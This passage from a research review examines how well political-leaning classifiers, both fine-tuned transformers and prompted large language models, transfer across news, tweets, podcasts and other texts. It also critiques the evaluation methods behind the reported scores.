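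The datasets come from a search of three public repositories (Hugging Face, Kaggle and Zenodo) for the term "politic", and all have labels for political leaning. The texts are in English and come from the United States. The four largest datasets were cut to 100,000 texts each, and labels on finer scales were merged into left, centre and right.

| Dataset | Kind of text | Texts | Average words | Left / centre / right | Source of labels |
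|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIGNEWS, balanced version | News | 100,000 | 557 | 33 / 33 / 33% | AllSides |
| CommonCrawl news | News | 100,000 | 516 | 33 / 33 / 33% | AllSides |
| Media political stance | News | 100,000 | 618 | 50 / 0 / 50% | AllSides |
| Article Bias Prediction | News | 37,550 | 1,084 | 35 / 29 / 37% | AllSides |
| Qbias | News | 21,715 | 66 | 47 / 20 / 33% | AllSides |
| Webis news bias 20 | News | 7,722 | 819 | 47 / 16 / 37% | AllSides |
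| Webis bias flipper 18 | News | 6,400 | 884 | 37 / 24 / 39% | AllSides |
| Political tweets | Tweets | 100,000 | 18 | 50 / 0 / 50% | Author's party |
| Party platforms | Statements | 11,557 | 60 | 53 / 0 / 47% | Party |
| Political podcasts | Episode descriptions | 11,047 | 101 | 48 / 0 / 52% | Podcast's known side |
| GPT-4 political ideologies | Statements | 3,200 | 62 | 50 / 0 / 50% | GPT-4 |
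| GPT-4 political bias | Statements | 612 | 11 | 30 / 29 / 41% | GPT-4 |

The tweets come from members of the Democratic and Republican parties, presumably mostly politicians. Results on these tweets are therefore little evidence of how well a classifier would work on ordinary users, who are harder to classify.

Five of the datasets have no centre class. Of the seven that do, six are news, and the other is a set of 612 statements written by GPT-4. Almost all the centrist texts in the collection are therefore news articles.

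### Duplicates and non-political texts

Volf and Simko looked for texts shared between datasets by comparing titles. When a title was missing, they took 50 characters from one text and searched for them in the other. They chose characters from the middle because the beginning and end of a web page often include unrelated material. The method gives only an estimate, since two articles that quote the same statement can match by mistake.

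Volf and Simko left both Webis datasets out of mixed training because of their large overlaps. Among the other ten, no dataset shared more than 2 per cent of its texts with another. This overlap check finds shared articles but not shared outlets, which matters for the results on news.

Volf and Simko also found that many CommonCrawl news articles were not about politics. Political DEBATE, a model that predicts whether a statement fits a text, classified only 33 per cent of them as political. Volf and Simko read examples and confirmed that most of the rest were about other subjects. They then removed the articles that the model had classified as non-political with a confidence above 0.99. They chose this threshold to avoid removing political articles by mistake, but they also report that the model's confidence exceeds 0.99 in 90 per cent of cases, so the threshold probably protected few political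 articles.

They did not filter the tweets. Political DEBATE had an F1 of 85.2 per cent on them, so it recognised about 74 per cent as political. Some of the remaining quarter must be political tweets that it missed, but others may be holiday greetings or congratulations, which contain little evidence of ideology. If a quarter of the tweets had no political content, a classifier that guessed on these and labelled all the others correctly would be about 87 per cent accurate.

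Classifiers that detect whether a text is political transfer to new datasets much better than those that detect its leaning. Volf and Simko trained classifiers for the first, simpler task on 28 datasets, leaving out one at a time. The datasets included product reviews, recipes and Reddit comments. BERT averaged an F1 of 97.6 per cent on the datasets in its training data and 93.3 per cent on those left out.

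### Models trained on one kind of text

Volf and Simko first tested other people's published models on 1,000 texts from each dataset. Two of these models were trained on AllSides news from the Article Bias Prediction dataset. One, based on BERT, had an F1 of 57 per cent on that dataset and 41 per cent on tweets. The other, based on DeBERTa, scored 65 per cent on the dataset and 57 per cent on tweets.

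The DeBERTa model's drop of 8 points understates its loss of accuracy, because guessing scores higher on the tweets. Guessing among three classes gives an F1 of about 33 per cent on Article Bias Prediction and 40 per cent on the tweets, which are all left or right. The DeBERTa model's margin over guessing therefore fell from 32 points to 17, and the BERT model's from 24 points to 1.

Transfer from tweets to news was no better. A smaller version of BERT trained on some of the same tweets scored 74 per cent on tweets, but between 53 and 57 per cent on six of the seven news datasets and 61 per cent on the other. Guessing would score 50 per cent, because the model chooses only between left and right. The score on tweets may be slightly too high, because the test could have included tweets from the training data.

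Volf and Simko then trained their own classifiers, each on up to 2,000 texts from a single dataset. The table shows average F1, in per cent, on the dataset used for training and on all the others.

| Model | Three classes: same dataset | Three classes: other datasets | Two classes: same dataset | Two classes: other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 71.3 | 37.9 | 86.1 | 49.2 |
| RoBERTa | 74.6 | 36.1 | 87.2 | 51.9 |
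| DeBERTa | 73.5 | 38.9 | 80.9 | 49.4 |
| POLITICS | 81.1 | 46.4 | 88.0 | 62.8 |

On other datasets, BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa did about as well as guessing. Only POLITICS kept a clear advantage over chance.

Podcast descriptions and tweets gave very different results, which the averages don't show. Every model scored above 99 per cent when trained and tested on podcast descriptions, but BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa then scored only 43 to 45 per cent on other datasets, below the 50 per cent expected from random guessing. Descriptions of the same podcast probably repeat the host's name and other standard text, so a classifier could learn to identify the show instead of its politics. When trained on tweets, POLITICS scored only 74.8 per cent on tweets but 66.7 per cent on other datasets, the second-best result of any training set with two classes. The tweets probably come from many more authors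 than the descriptions do, which would make memorising each author less useful. A high score on familiar data can therefore be a sign that a model will do poorly on other text, and short, informal texts are not necessarily poor training data.

### Leaving one dataset out

The main experiment simulates having no labels for the target domain. Volf and Simko trained a classifier on nine datasets, tested it on the tenth, and repeated this for each of the ten. They added extra centre texts to the training data because the classifiers otherwise predicted left and right too often, and giving the existing centre texts more weight did not solve the problem.

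With up to 2,000 texts from each dataset, the average F1 on the left-out dataset was 49.4 per cent for BERT, 52.1 for RoBERTa, 52.6 for DeBERTa and 60.8 for POLITICS. Volf and Simko then took up to 10,000 texts from each, about 100,000 in total, and adjusted the training settings for POLITICS and for DeBERTa large, a bigger version of DeBERTa. POLITICS averaged 84.9 per cent on the datasets it had trained on and 64.1 on the one left out. DeBERTa large averaged 75.4 and 66.2.

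Finally, they trained both models on all ten datasets. The transfer loss for each dataset is the difference between the models' scores on it when it is included in training and when it is left out.

| Dataset tested | POLITICS: left out | POLITICS: included | DeBERTa large: left out | DeBERTa large: included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article Bias Prediction | 63.1 | 84.6 | 64.3 | 89.0 |
| BIGNEWS | 60.6 | 89.2 | 52.0 | 88.6 |
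| CommonCrawl news | 58.0 | 85.1 | 45.9 | 88.9 |
| Qbias | 42.9 | 51.0 | 42.3 | 57.9 |
| GPT-4 political bias | 45.9 | 84.2 | 46.0 | 86.9 |
| Media political stance | 72.7 | 91.1 | 77.9 | 93.1 |
| Political tweets | 62.0 | 76.2 | 71.3 | 82.1 |
| Party platforms | 70.0 | 77.3 | 75.0 | 85.6 |
| Political podcasts | 79.1 | 99.5 | 91.2 | 99.8 |
| GPT-4 political ideologies | 86.5 | 97.5 | 96.2 | 99.6 |
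| Average | 64.1 | 83.6 | 66.2 | 87.2 |

On tweets, the transfer loss was 14.2 points for POLITICS and 10.8 for DeBERTa large. Tweets were also somewhat harder to classify than the other texts. With tweets in the training data, POLITICS scored 76.2 per cent on them and averaged 84.4 on the other nine datasets, a difficulty gap of 8.2 points. The gap for DeBERTa large was 5.6 points. The lack of tweets in training therefore accounted for more than half of the drop for both models.

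DeBERTa large lost 43 points on CommonCrawl news and 37 on BIGNEWS, far more than on tweets, although the training data still included four other news datasets. One reason is the number of classes. The first five datasets in the table have a centre class, and DeBERTa large averaged 50.1 per cent on them when they were left out, compared with 82.3 on the other five, which have two classes. Its small lead over POLITICS comes entirely from the two-class datasets. POLITICS did better on the three-class datasets, averaging 54.1 per cent.

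Qbias was difficult even for classifiers trained on it. Its texts are short, and AllSides matched them by story, so a text's subject is little help in predicting its political leaning.

### The missing centre

A classifier that can answer left, centre or right has a disadvantage on the tweets, because every "centre" answer counts as wrong. If it labels 30 per cent of tweets "centre" and is correct on 70 per cent of the rest, its accuracy is 0.70 × 70, or 49 per cent. Random guessing between left and right would score about 50 per cent, even though the classifier does better than chance on the tweets it labels left or right.

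F1 falls less than accuracy. Let c be the share of tweets that the classifier calls "centre", and p the share of its left and right answers that are correct. If it treats both sides alike, precision is p and recall is p(1 − c), so

F1 = 2p(1 − c) / (2 − c)

In the example, F1 is 2 × 0.7 × 0.7 / 1.7, or about 58 per cent. Volf and Simko seem to calculate their scores this way, because F1 is sometimes higher than accuracy on datasets without a centre class. On Media political stance, for instance, DeBERTa large has an F1 of 93.1 and an accuracy of 91.6.

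Random guessing among three classes would call a third of the tweets "centre" and get half of the others right, which gives an F1 of 40 per cent. When Volf and Simko left tweets out of the smaller mixture, BERT scored 41.0 per cent on them, RoBERTa 40.9 and DeBERTa 43.7. These models may have learned nothing that works on tweets, but a classifier that called half the tweets "centre" and got about 60 per cent of the others right would also score 40.

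The same effect could account for the whole transfer loss on tweets. A classifier with tweets in its training data can learn that a tweet is never "centre", just as it can learn an outlet's label from its style. DeBERTa large, when trained with tweets, has an accuracy and F1 of 82.1 per cent on them, so it must have labelled very few of them "centre". If the version trained without tweets labelled 23 per cent of them "centre" but was equally good at telling left from right, its F1 would be 71.3 per cent, which is what Volf and Simko measured. POLITICS would have to label 31 per cent of them "centre" for this to explain its loss.

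The real shares were probably lower, because Volf and Simko used labelled tweets to choose which version of each classifier to keep, and this favours versions that rarely predict "centre". Their example confusion matrices for the tuned models are for Article Bias Prediction, so they don't show what the real shares were. A simple check would be to ignore the "centre" score and choose left or right, whichever scores higher.

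A classifier that never labels a tweet "centre" has a serious flaw if it is used on the public, because many ordinary users are moderates and many of their tweets take no side. Never predicting "centre" helped the classifier score 82.1 per cent, but it would cause errors on such tweets.

### Diversity and quantity

Models trained on nine datasets did better on new texts than models trained on one. For POLITICS with three classes, the average F1 on unseen datasets rose from 46.4 to 60.8 per cent. But the mixture contained at least eight times as many training texts. Volf and Simko did not compare a mixture with a single dataset of the same size, for example 2,000 texts from nine datasets against 2,000 from one.

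The larger quantity of text probably explains only part of the 14-point gain, so diversity seems to help on average. In tests by Hong and colleagues, training BERT on many more articles from the same outlets helped it only a little on unseen outlets. When Volf and Simko went from 2,000 to 10,000 texts per dataset and also improved the training settings, POLITICS gained only 3.3 points on left-out datasets.

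The evidence is weaker for tweets. The published DeBERTa model trained only on AllSides news scored 57 per cent on them. None of the four models trained on the smaller mixture did better; POLITICS came closest, with 55.4. DeBERTa large reached 71.3 with the larger mixture, but it had about 100,000 training texts, while Article Bias Prediction contains fewer than 38,000 in total. The nine other datasets also included party platforms, which, like the tweets, are short and take their labels from a party. Leaving the platforms out of training along with the tweets would show whether the gain came from variety or mostly from the platforms.

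### Choosing a version with labels from the left-out dataset

During training, the program saves copies of the classifier at regular intervals, and the researcher keeps the one that does best on a set of validation texts. In the leave-one-out test, Volf and Simko took up to 1,000 validation texts from the left-out dataset. They used different texts for the final test, but a researcher with no labelled tweets could not choose a copy this way.

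The choice of copy clearly affected some results. In the run that left out GPT-4 political ideologies, the chosen copy of DeBERTa large scored 96.2 per cent on that dataset but only 62.3 per cent on the datasets it had trained on. A researcher who had only the training datasets for validation would almost certainly have kept a different copy. In the run that left out Article Bias Prediction, F1 on that dataset peaked after about 7,000 training steps and fell with further training.

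Volf and Simko also adjusted the general training settings to do well on Article Bias Prediction, so that dataset's left-out scores are especially doubtful estimates of performance on new text. All the left-out scores are likely somewhat too high, so the transfer losses are likely somewhat too low.

Volf and Simko trained the final models on all ten datasets and selected them using 100 validation texts from each. This is realistic, but it favours versions that fit familiar datasets, and those may not be the best for new text. Users therefore cannot infer from the average of 66.2 per cent how well the final DeBERTa model will perform on a new kind of text. Volf and Simko write that only datasets not yet published, or examples written for the purpose, can show how well their models generalise.

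### Outlets shared between news datasets

A news dataset left out of training may share outlets with the datasets that remain. If Breitbart articles appear in both BIGNEWS and Article Bias Prediction, a classifier trained on one can recognise Breitbart's style in the other. Volf and Simko acknowledge that they did not test whether their models had learned the characteristics of particular outlets.

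POLITICS has a further advantage because Liu and colleagues had already trained it on BIGNEWS, using each outlet's political leaning to decide which articles belonged together. BIGNEWS was therefore not really new to it, even when it was the dataset left out. POLITICS beat DeBERTa large by 9 points on BIGNEWS and 12 on CommonCrawl news, its widest margins on any left-out dataset. On tweets, where knowing news outlets should matter less, it was 9 points behind.

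Chatterjee and Bauer (2026), in *Beyond Ideological Similarity*, got much lower scores with a stricter test that excluded every outlet in the test set from both stages of training. They first continued RoBERTa's training on the matched version of BIGNEWS, with objectives similar to those of POLITICS, and then fine-tuned it on Article Bias Prediction.

| Test on Article Bias Prediction | RoBERTa | With training on BIGNEWS |
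|---|---|---|
| Volf and Simko: dataset left out, outlets possibly shared | 48.4 | 61.4 |
| Chatterjee and Bauer: no shared outlets | 34.4 | 35.6 |

The first row uses the mixture with 2,000 texts per dataset. Training on BIGNEWS raised the score by 13 points there, but by only about 1 point when the test outlets were new. The best of Chatterjee and Bauer's other versions, which also learned to predict an article's themes, reached 38.6. The two studies used different training data, and Chatterjee and Bauer's model was not POLITICS, so shared outlets may not explain the entire difference. The difference is still large enough to cast doubt on whether the left-out scores on news show transfer to new outlets.

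RoBERTa also got better at telling left from right, which the F1 scores don't show. In Chatterjee and Bauer's test, it initially labelled 42.2 per cent of left and right articles correctly and put 42.7 per cent on the opposite side, so when it chose a side, it was right about half the time. After training on a third of the matched BIGNEWS articles, the figures were 39.2 and 21.3 per cent, so about 65 per cent of its left and right answers were correct. Training on all the articles raised this to 70 per cent. But the trained model called about 40 per cent of left and right articles "centre", which cancelled most of the gain in F1. Training a model to compare left and right coverage therefore seems to help it tell them apart in new outlets, though much less than Volf and Simko's scores for POLITICS suggest.

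### Why added data can help in one test and hurt in another

Mixing helped in the leave-one-out test, where the target domain had no labels. In the 2019 experiment by Yan and colleagues, the target domain did have labels, and adding congressional speeches to the labelled media articles never helped and usually made a classifier worse. These results don't conflict, because the experiments tested different conditions.

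An invented example shows how both results can hold. Suppose the right weight for a phrase is 1.0 in tweets and 0.6 in every other kind of text. A researcher without labelled tweets can ignore the phrase, which gives an error of 1.0, or use the weight from other texts, which reduces the error to 0.4. Now suppose the researcher has enough labelled tweets to estimate the weight to within about 0.1. If tweets make up a tenth of a mixed training set, adding the other texts moves the estimate to about 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 1.0 = 0.64 and increases the error to 0.36. The mixture would still be better if there were so few tweets that the estimate from them alone was off by 0.5.

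Volf and Simko's results fit this explanation. POLITICS scored 74.8 per cent on tweets after training only on tweets, with no more than 2,000 of them. Training on up to 10,000 texts from each of the ten datasets, including the tweets, raised this only to 76.2 per cent. Averaged over the ten datasets, separate classifiers trained on one dataset each scored 83.6 per cent, the same as a single classifier trained on all of them. This comparison is rough because the separate classifiers had fewer training texts, but those for datasets with two classes could not wrongly predict "centre".

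Mixing did not lower the average, although it did harm in the 2019 experiment. One reason may be that a transformer, unlike a word-counting classifier, can use a phrase differently in a tweet and a news article if its training data includes both.

A small number of labelled tweets was more useful for classifying tweets than a much larger amount of other text. With up to 2,000 labelled tweets, even BERT scored 71.6 per cent, about the same as DeBERTa large with roughly 100,000 texts of other kinds. BERT did have an easier task, since it chose between two answers instead of three. A research team could realistically label 2,000 tweets, but finding ordinary users whose politics are known is harder.

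Even then, the labelled tweets need to cover the subjects the classifier will be used on. Chatterjee and Bauer also used MITweet, a collection of tweets labelled left, centre or right on twelve aspects of politics, such as military force and diplomatic strategy. RoBERTa's macro F1 was 50.7 per cent when all the aspects appeared in training, but 27.5 per cent on aspects missing from the training data. On the missing aspects, it put 62 per cent of left and right tweets on the opposite side, although the result varied widely between groups of aspects. Additional training on news raised F1 by at most 0.6 points in either case. So a change of subject within Twitter can lower a classifier's performance as much as a change from another kind of text to tweets.

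### Rewriting texts instead of collecting them

Researchers who can't find labelled texts of many kinds can try to create them. *Ideology Prediction of German Political Texts* cites Volf and Simko's mixture of datasets as one answer to domain shift, but instead uses a language model to rewrite speeches and voting-guide statements in other styles.

Rewriting gives every style the same subjects and the same mix of labels, which is rare in real collections. A classifier trained on such data can't learn that tweets are never "centre", because each imitation tweet has the same label as the speech or statement it came from. But a rewritten text is useful only if it keeps the original's position. The Munich team checked this for the voting-guide statements by comparing numerical representations of each original and its rewrite. The average similarity was 0.74, where 1 means identical, and the team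 concluded that rewriting had introduced no fundamental bias. This is weak evidence, because "we should introduce a wealth tax" and "we should not introduce a wealth tax" would probably also score high. Asking people which parties would agree with each rewritten text would be a better check.

The team trained all 13 models on the same mixture, so comparing them does not show how much the rewritten texts contributed. Training one of the models on only the original texts and testing it on the same real tweets would show this.

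Imitation tweets also lack much of what makes real ones difficult, such as replies that make no sense without the post they answer. Online text is more varied than any of these mixtures. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) needed to label about 1.4 million documents, many of them web pages, as left, right or neutral. They tried fine-tuned transformers similar to BERT, including the recent ModernBERT, but none performed well on such varied documents, so they prompted two large language models instead. They did not test Volf and Simko's models.

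## Asking a language model instead of training a classifier

A large language model can label a text without any training on labelled political texts. The researcher writes a prompt containing instructions, such as "answer left, centre or right", followed by the text, and the model answers. This is called zero-shot prompting. In few-shot prompting, the researcher also puts a handful of labelled examples, known as demonstrations, into the prompt. If x is the text and (x₁, y₁) to (xₖ, yₖ) are the demonstrations, the answer is normally the label y with the highest probability

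P(y | instructions, x₁, y₁, …, xₖ, yₖ, x)

Zero-shot prompting uses no demonstrations (k = 0). Prompting doesn't change the model's weights, so demonstrations affect only the answer to the prompt that contains them.

Prompting a large language model could avoid the drop in accuracy between domains because it doesn't require a labelled source domain. Developers train these models on news, speeches, social media posts and much else, and training that doesn't involve predicting AllSides labels doesn't reward a model for using house style as a substitute for ideology.

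Prompting a language model could hide the drop in accuracy rather than prevent it. A prompted model has no source-domain score for comparison, so researchers can find out that it does badly on tweets only by labeling some. Its training data may also reveal how well-known outlets and politicians lean, which would raise its scores on their texts but not on posts by unknown users. Concept shift also remains possible, because the model's use of "left" may differ from that of the labels.

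### Asking for positions and averaging them

The first tests of this approach used politicians' texts. In 2023, Petter Törnberg reported that GPT-4 labelled political tweets better than experts and crowd workers did, even without labelled examples in the prompt. *Whose Side Are You On?* lists his study among several that tested language models on sources with clearly distinct ideologies, such as tweets from liberal and conservative politicians.

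Le Mens and Gallego (2024), in *Positioning Political Texts with Large Language Models by Asking and Averaging*, asked for a position instead of a category. Their prompt told the model that a tweet came from a member of Congress and asked for a score from 0 (extremely left) to 100 (extremely right), or "NA" if the tweet had no political content. To place a politician, they averaged the scores of the politician's tweets:

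position = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₘ) / m

where m is the number of tweets that received a score. They placed party manifestos and speeches in the same way, one sentence at a time.

Averaging tweet scores works best for people who write about politics often. Suppose a single tweet's score typically differs from its author's true position by 20 points, and these errors are independent. The average then has a typical error of about 2.6 points (20/√60) for a senator with 60 scored tweets out of 100, and about 7.1 points (20/√8) for an ordinary user with only 8 out of 100.

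Le Mens and Gallego tested the method on 899 individual tweets, on 98 senators with 100 tweets each, on 18 British manifestos, and on 36 speeches in ten languages from a European Parliament debate about coal subsidies. The benchmarks were readers' ratings for the tweets and speeches, roll-call votes for the senators, and experts' coding for the manifestos. The best models' scores correlated with these benchmarks at above 0.90. Putting all of a senator's tweets into one prompt worked about as well as scoring them separately, but scoring a whole manifesto at once worked less well than scoring it sentence by sentence.

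The manifestos had been public for years, so the models' training data could have included them or commentary on them. The individual tweets are a better test because members of Congress posted them after GPT-4's training data ended in September 2021. However, GPT-4 Turbo's training data runs to December 2023 and could include the tweets, which readers rated in November 2023. The correlation of 0.90 for the original GPT-4 is therefore more reliable evidence than the higher correlations for its successors.

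### The comparison with BERT

Le Mens and Gallego also fine-tuned BERT to predict the author's party, using close to a million tweets by members of the two previous Congresses. They calculated a tweet's position as how typical it was of Republicans minus how typical it was of Democrats. About 20 readers had rated each test tweet without knowing who wrote it.

| Method | Correlation with readers' ratings | Tweets scored, out of 899 | Correlation among Democrats' tweets only |
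|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | 0.94 | 469 | 0.72 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 0.92 | 557 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 0.90 | 614 | 0.69 |
| Llama 3 8B (2024) | 0.80 | 893 | 0.57 |
| BERT, fine-tuned | 0.78 | 899 | 0.44 |
| Word counting | 0.66 | 899 | 0.40 |

BERT had been trained on tweets by the same kind of author as those it was tested on, and probably by many of the same people. It still did worse than prompted models given no labelled tweets, which is good evidence for prompting. This was partly because BERT learned only from party labels, and its results were weakest within parties.

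The gap between 0.94 and 0.78 overstates GPT-4 Turbo's advantage, because it answered "NA" for almost half the tweets while BERT had to score them all. Readers also found the skipped tweets less political. A fairer comparison uses the 598 tweets that at least 15 readers considered political enough to rate. On these, BERT's scores correlated at 0.63 with the rating of one randomly chosen reader. GPT-4o reached 0.70 on the 524 it scored. Le Mens and Gallego calculate that BERT predicted a reader's rating as well as the average of three other readers would, and GPT-4o as well as the average of seven. Llama 3 8B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, did as well as BERT.

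The skipped tweets can also distort a study's results. GPT-4o scored 67 per cent of the Republicans' tweets but only 56 per cent of the Democrats', so a sample split equally between the parties became 54 per cent Republican. The Republicans may have written more political tweets. But if the model is less likely to recognise one side's tweets as political, dropping the "NA" answers will make a platform look further left or right than it is.

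### Choosing demonstrations

*Whose Side Are You On?* tested whether demonstrations help on three datasets with different kinds of labels. The YouTube labels come from the politics of the Twitter users who shared each video. In the Ad Fontes dataset, at least three experts from across the political spectrum rated each news article. The labels on the AllSides articles nearly always match the outlet's rating.

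For each text, the program ranks labelled examples by how closely their words match the text's words in meaning. It also favours a set of examples that together cover the whole text, so a headline about Trump and a COVID-19 video would get some examples about Trump and some about the pandemic. The program then goes down the list and picks equal numbers of liberal, neutral and conservative examples to show the model, skipping any class that is already full. Otherwise, a headline on a subject that one side dominates might get examples with only one label, and the model might copy that label.

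The table shows accuracy with three classes.

| Method | YouTube videos | Ad Fontes articles | AllSides articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa trained on the dataset, title only | 57% | 35% | 52% |
| GPT-4o, title only | 64% | 69% | 50% |
| GPT-4o, title and 12 demonstrations | 69% | 74% | 55% |
| GPT-4o, name of outlet or channel only | 63% | 80% | 88% |
| GPT-4o, title, name and 12 demonstrations | 74% | 87% | 87% |

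Twelve demonstrations raised GPT-4o's accuracy on titles by 5 points in every dataset. When the program chose eight demonstrations from only 500 labelled texts, GPT-4o scored 66, 74 and 52 per cent. RoBERTa is a weak comparison, at least on Ad Fontes. It scored 35 per cent there after training on more than 33,000 articles, which is barely better than guessing and suggests that the training failed.

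Poorly chosen demonstrations can be worse than none. Mistral 7B, a much smaller model, labelled 61 per cent of the YouTube titles correctly without demonstrations but 52 per cent with eight random ones. On Ad Fontes, its accuracy fell from 57 to 49 per cent. Using the program to choose the eight demonstrations only returned accuracy to 61 per cent on the YouTube titles and 57 per cent on Ad Fontes.

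All the demonstrations came from the same dataset as the text being labelled, so the study does not show whether news headlines would help a model label tweets. They might lower its accuracy, since even examples from the right domain lowered Mistral's when they did not suit the text. Someone with 500 labelled tweets could choose demonstrations from them, but prompting was supposed to remove the need for labelled tweets.

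### Low scores on news and the labels behind them

GPT-4o labelled 69 per cent of Ad Fontes titles correctly but only 50 per cent of AllSides titles. The difference probably arises because the Ad Fontes experts judged individual articles, whereas an AllSides label mostly reflects which outlet published the article. Style is unlikely to be the main cause, since both datasets consist of American news. The model's high scores in Le Mens and Gallego's study, and on the television segments scored by Dutta and colleagues, were also measured against people's judgements of the text.

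Ratings from a newer model give a rough estimate of how much the choice of labels matters. Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, used GPT-5.2 to rate 13,777 political articles on a five-point scale from very left to very right. Nearly equal numbers came from five left-leaning, five centrist and five right-leaning outlets. GPT-5.2 rated 61 per cent of the articles neutral, although only about a third came from centrist outlets. At least 28 per cent were therefore rated neutral but came from left- or right-leaning outlets, so the ratings could match the outlet labels for at most about 72 per cent of the articles.

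That ceiling is useful only if GPT-5.2 rates the articles correctly. Xia and colleagues compared its ratings with human labels for 25 articles and 75 summaries of them, and 80 per cent matched. The sample is small, and the texts are not independent because each article appears in four versions. Because most articles were rated neutral, labelling every text "neutral" might have matched 60 per cent or more.

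Outlet labels can't fully explain low scores on AllSides news, because the two researchers who labelled short news items for Wang and colleagues matched those labels far more often than GPT-4o did. The researchers labelled only 60 items and had the advantage of knowing what the three categories were meant to capture, but GPT-4o still seems to have missed some slant they could see.

### Scores on ordinary users' posts

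The best evidence on ordinary users comes from Lee and colleagues, who tested two models from 2024 on Debate.org and Reddit. GPT-4o did better than classifiers trained on each site's own texts. On single texts, Llama 3.1 8B did slightly better than the best trained classifier on Debate.org (macro F1 of 0.619 versus 0.612) but worse on Reddit (0.534 versus 0.579). A small prompted model can therefore be less accurate than a conventional classifier trained on labeled texts from the same site.

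The table lists zero-shot results from different kinds of text. The measures differ, so the scores are comparable only where the last two columns match.

| Text | Model | Year of study | Score | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets by members of Congress | GPT-4 | 2024 | Correlation 0.90 | Readers' ratings |
| News articles and summaries | GPT-5.2 | 2026 | 80% (five classes) | Human labels |
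| Ad Fontes titles | GPT-4o | 2025 | 69% (three classes) | Experts' ratings of articles |
| YouTube titles | GPT-4o | 2025 | 64% (three classes) | Politics of people who shared the video |
| AllSides news, full articles | GPT-4o | 2026 | 62% (three classes) | Mostly the outlet's rating |
| AllSides news, short excerpts | GPT-4o | 2026 | 45% (three classes) | The outlet's rating |
| Debate.org, one argument | GPT-4o | 2026 | F1 0.647 (two classes) | User's stated party |
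| Reddit, one user's comments in one forum | GPT-4o | 2026 | F1 0.624 (two classes) | Partisan forum in which the user was popular |

The scores in the two bottom rows are not far above chance. But the labels describe the user, and many of the texts are about music, sport or science, so even a perfect reader would often find no evidence of the user's ideology. The models in the table are also older than the best ones available in late 2026, which may do better.

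Lee and colleagues' results by subject support the view that the content of the texts limits accuracy. When they combined each user's texts on a subject, GPT-4o's F1 on Debate.org was 0.750 for politics, 0.742 for religion and 0.698 for science, and lower for sport, music and films. Subjects that were easy on Debate.org also tended to be easy on Reddit, with a correlation of 0.67 between the sites. Broadly the same subjects were easy and hard for Llama. A prompted model's accuracy may therefore depend more on the subject than on the platform.

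GPT-4o's confidence ratings also helped show which of its answers to trust. Lee and colleagues prompted it to rate its confidence from 1 to 5. Its F1 was around 0.5 on texts with the lowest rating and above 0.8 on those with the highest. Most Reddit texts received low ratings, so keeping only answers with high ratings would leave most of those texts unlabelled.

These Reddit users were probably easier to classify than most. Lee and colleagues chose people whose comments were well received in r/Conservative or r/democrats, two openly partisan forums. They resemble the politically active group on Twitter more than the politically modest one. Five annotators who read samples of the comments identified the users' side correctly 85 per cent of the time on average, and would be unlikely to do as well with people who rarely discuss politics.

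Researchers already use prompted models on social media at scale, sometimes after checking them on a different kind of text. *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026) uses Llama 3.3 70B to place political Facebook posts between left and right. The model was 98 per cent accurate on a set of paired left and right statements and 84.5 per cent accurate on statements drawn from a Pew survey about the values of Harris and Trump supporters. Both sets consist of clear statements of opinion, which Facebook posts often are not. Relying on these figures for the posts assumes that accuracy in one domain carries over to another, an assumption that fails for trained classifiers.

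A prompt can include instructions for handling some of the difficulties of tweets. The prompt in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) offers four answers: "not political", "political left", "political right" and "political neutral". Under its rules, mentioning a politician is not enough for a tweet to count as left or right, and sarcasm counts only if the stance is unambiguous. Adding a neutral answer to a prompt takes one sentence, whereas a trained classifier would need labelled neutral tweets. Labelled tweets are still needed to test whether the model applies the rule correctly.

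### Turning the question into a hypothesis

*Political DEBATE* (Burnham, Kahn and colleagues, 2024) describes an approach between training a classifier and prompting a large model. The researchers trained two versions of DeBERTa, with 86 million and 304 million parameters, to do natural language inference, which means judging whether a statement (the hypothesis) is true given a text (the premise). For example, the premise could be a tweet by Donald Trump about a snowy day in New York, "we need global warming!", and the hypothesis "Donald Trump supports global warming". The model then classifies the hypothesis as either following from the premise or not.

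A researcher can apply the same model to a new question by writing a new hypothesis. To train the model, Burnham and colleagues collected 201,691 political documents, including tweets, news and legislation, and paired them with 852 hypotheses about a document's subject, its author's stance, hate speech or events. They kept some hypotheses out of training and tested the model on those.

Averaged over all four tasks, the two DEBATE models did better than Llama 3.1 8B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was then among the best large models. The gaps were largest on hate speech, where definitions vary and the DEBATE models had trained on the ones used in the datasets. On tweets that quote another tweet, which often contain two people's opinions, Claude scored 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The larger DEBATE model scored 0.88, but it had trained on tweets of this kind. The comparison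 is therefore better evidence of how well a small model can answer new questions about familiar kinds of text than of how well it can handle unfamiliar kinds. Burnham and colleagues expect large models to generalise better to tasks unlike those in their data.

GPT-4 and GPT-4o had also relabeled every document, and those on which the models disagreed with the original label had been discarded. This removes errors but also texts that are hard to interpret, so any model would score higher on the test than on unfiltered tweets.

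The DEBATE models can learn new tasks from few examples. An earlier team had trained a transformer on 2,000 labelled tweets to identify tweets that played down the threat of COVID-19. When Burnham and colleagues tried the same task, the larger DEBATE model matched that classifier with 10 labelled tweets and was slightly better with 25, at 88 per cent accuracy. If the same held for ideology, a few dozen labelled tweets from the target domain could be enough to adapt the model.

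None of these tests covered left-right ideology. Burnham and colleagues recommend short hypotheses about commonly understood concepts that a reader can judge from the text alone, such as whether the author supports a policy. "The author is left-wing" doesn't fit that advice well, because it combines many policies and judging it often requires knowing who wrote the text. A researcher could instead test separate hypotheses about issues such as taxes, abortion and gun control, then combine the answers. Tweets that take no position on any of these issues would remain unclassified.

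### Recognising the source

GPT-4o classified AllSides articles with 88 per cent accuracy when given only the outlet's name, which shows that it already associates American outlets with political leanings. A prompted model can therefore use the source as a shortcut, just as a trained classifier can. Holding out some outlets, as Baly and colleagues did for BERT, would not prevent this, because GPT-4o did not need the labelled articles to learn the shortcut.

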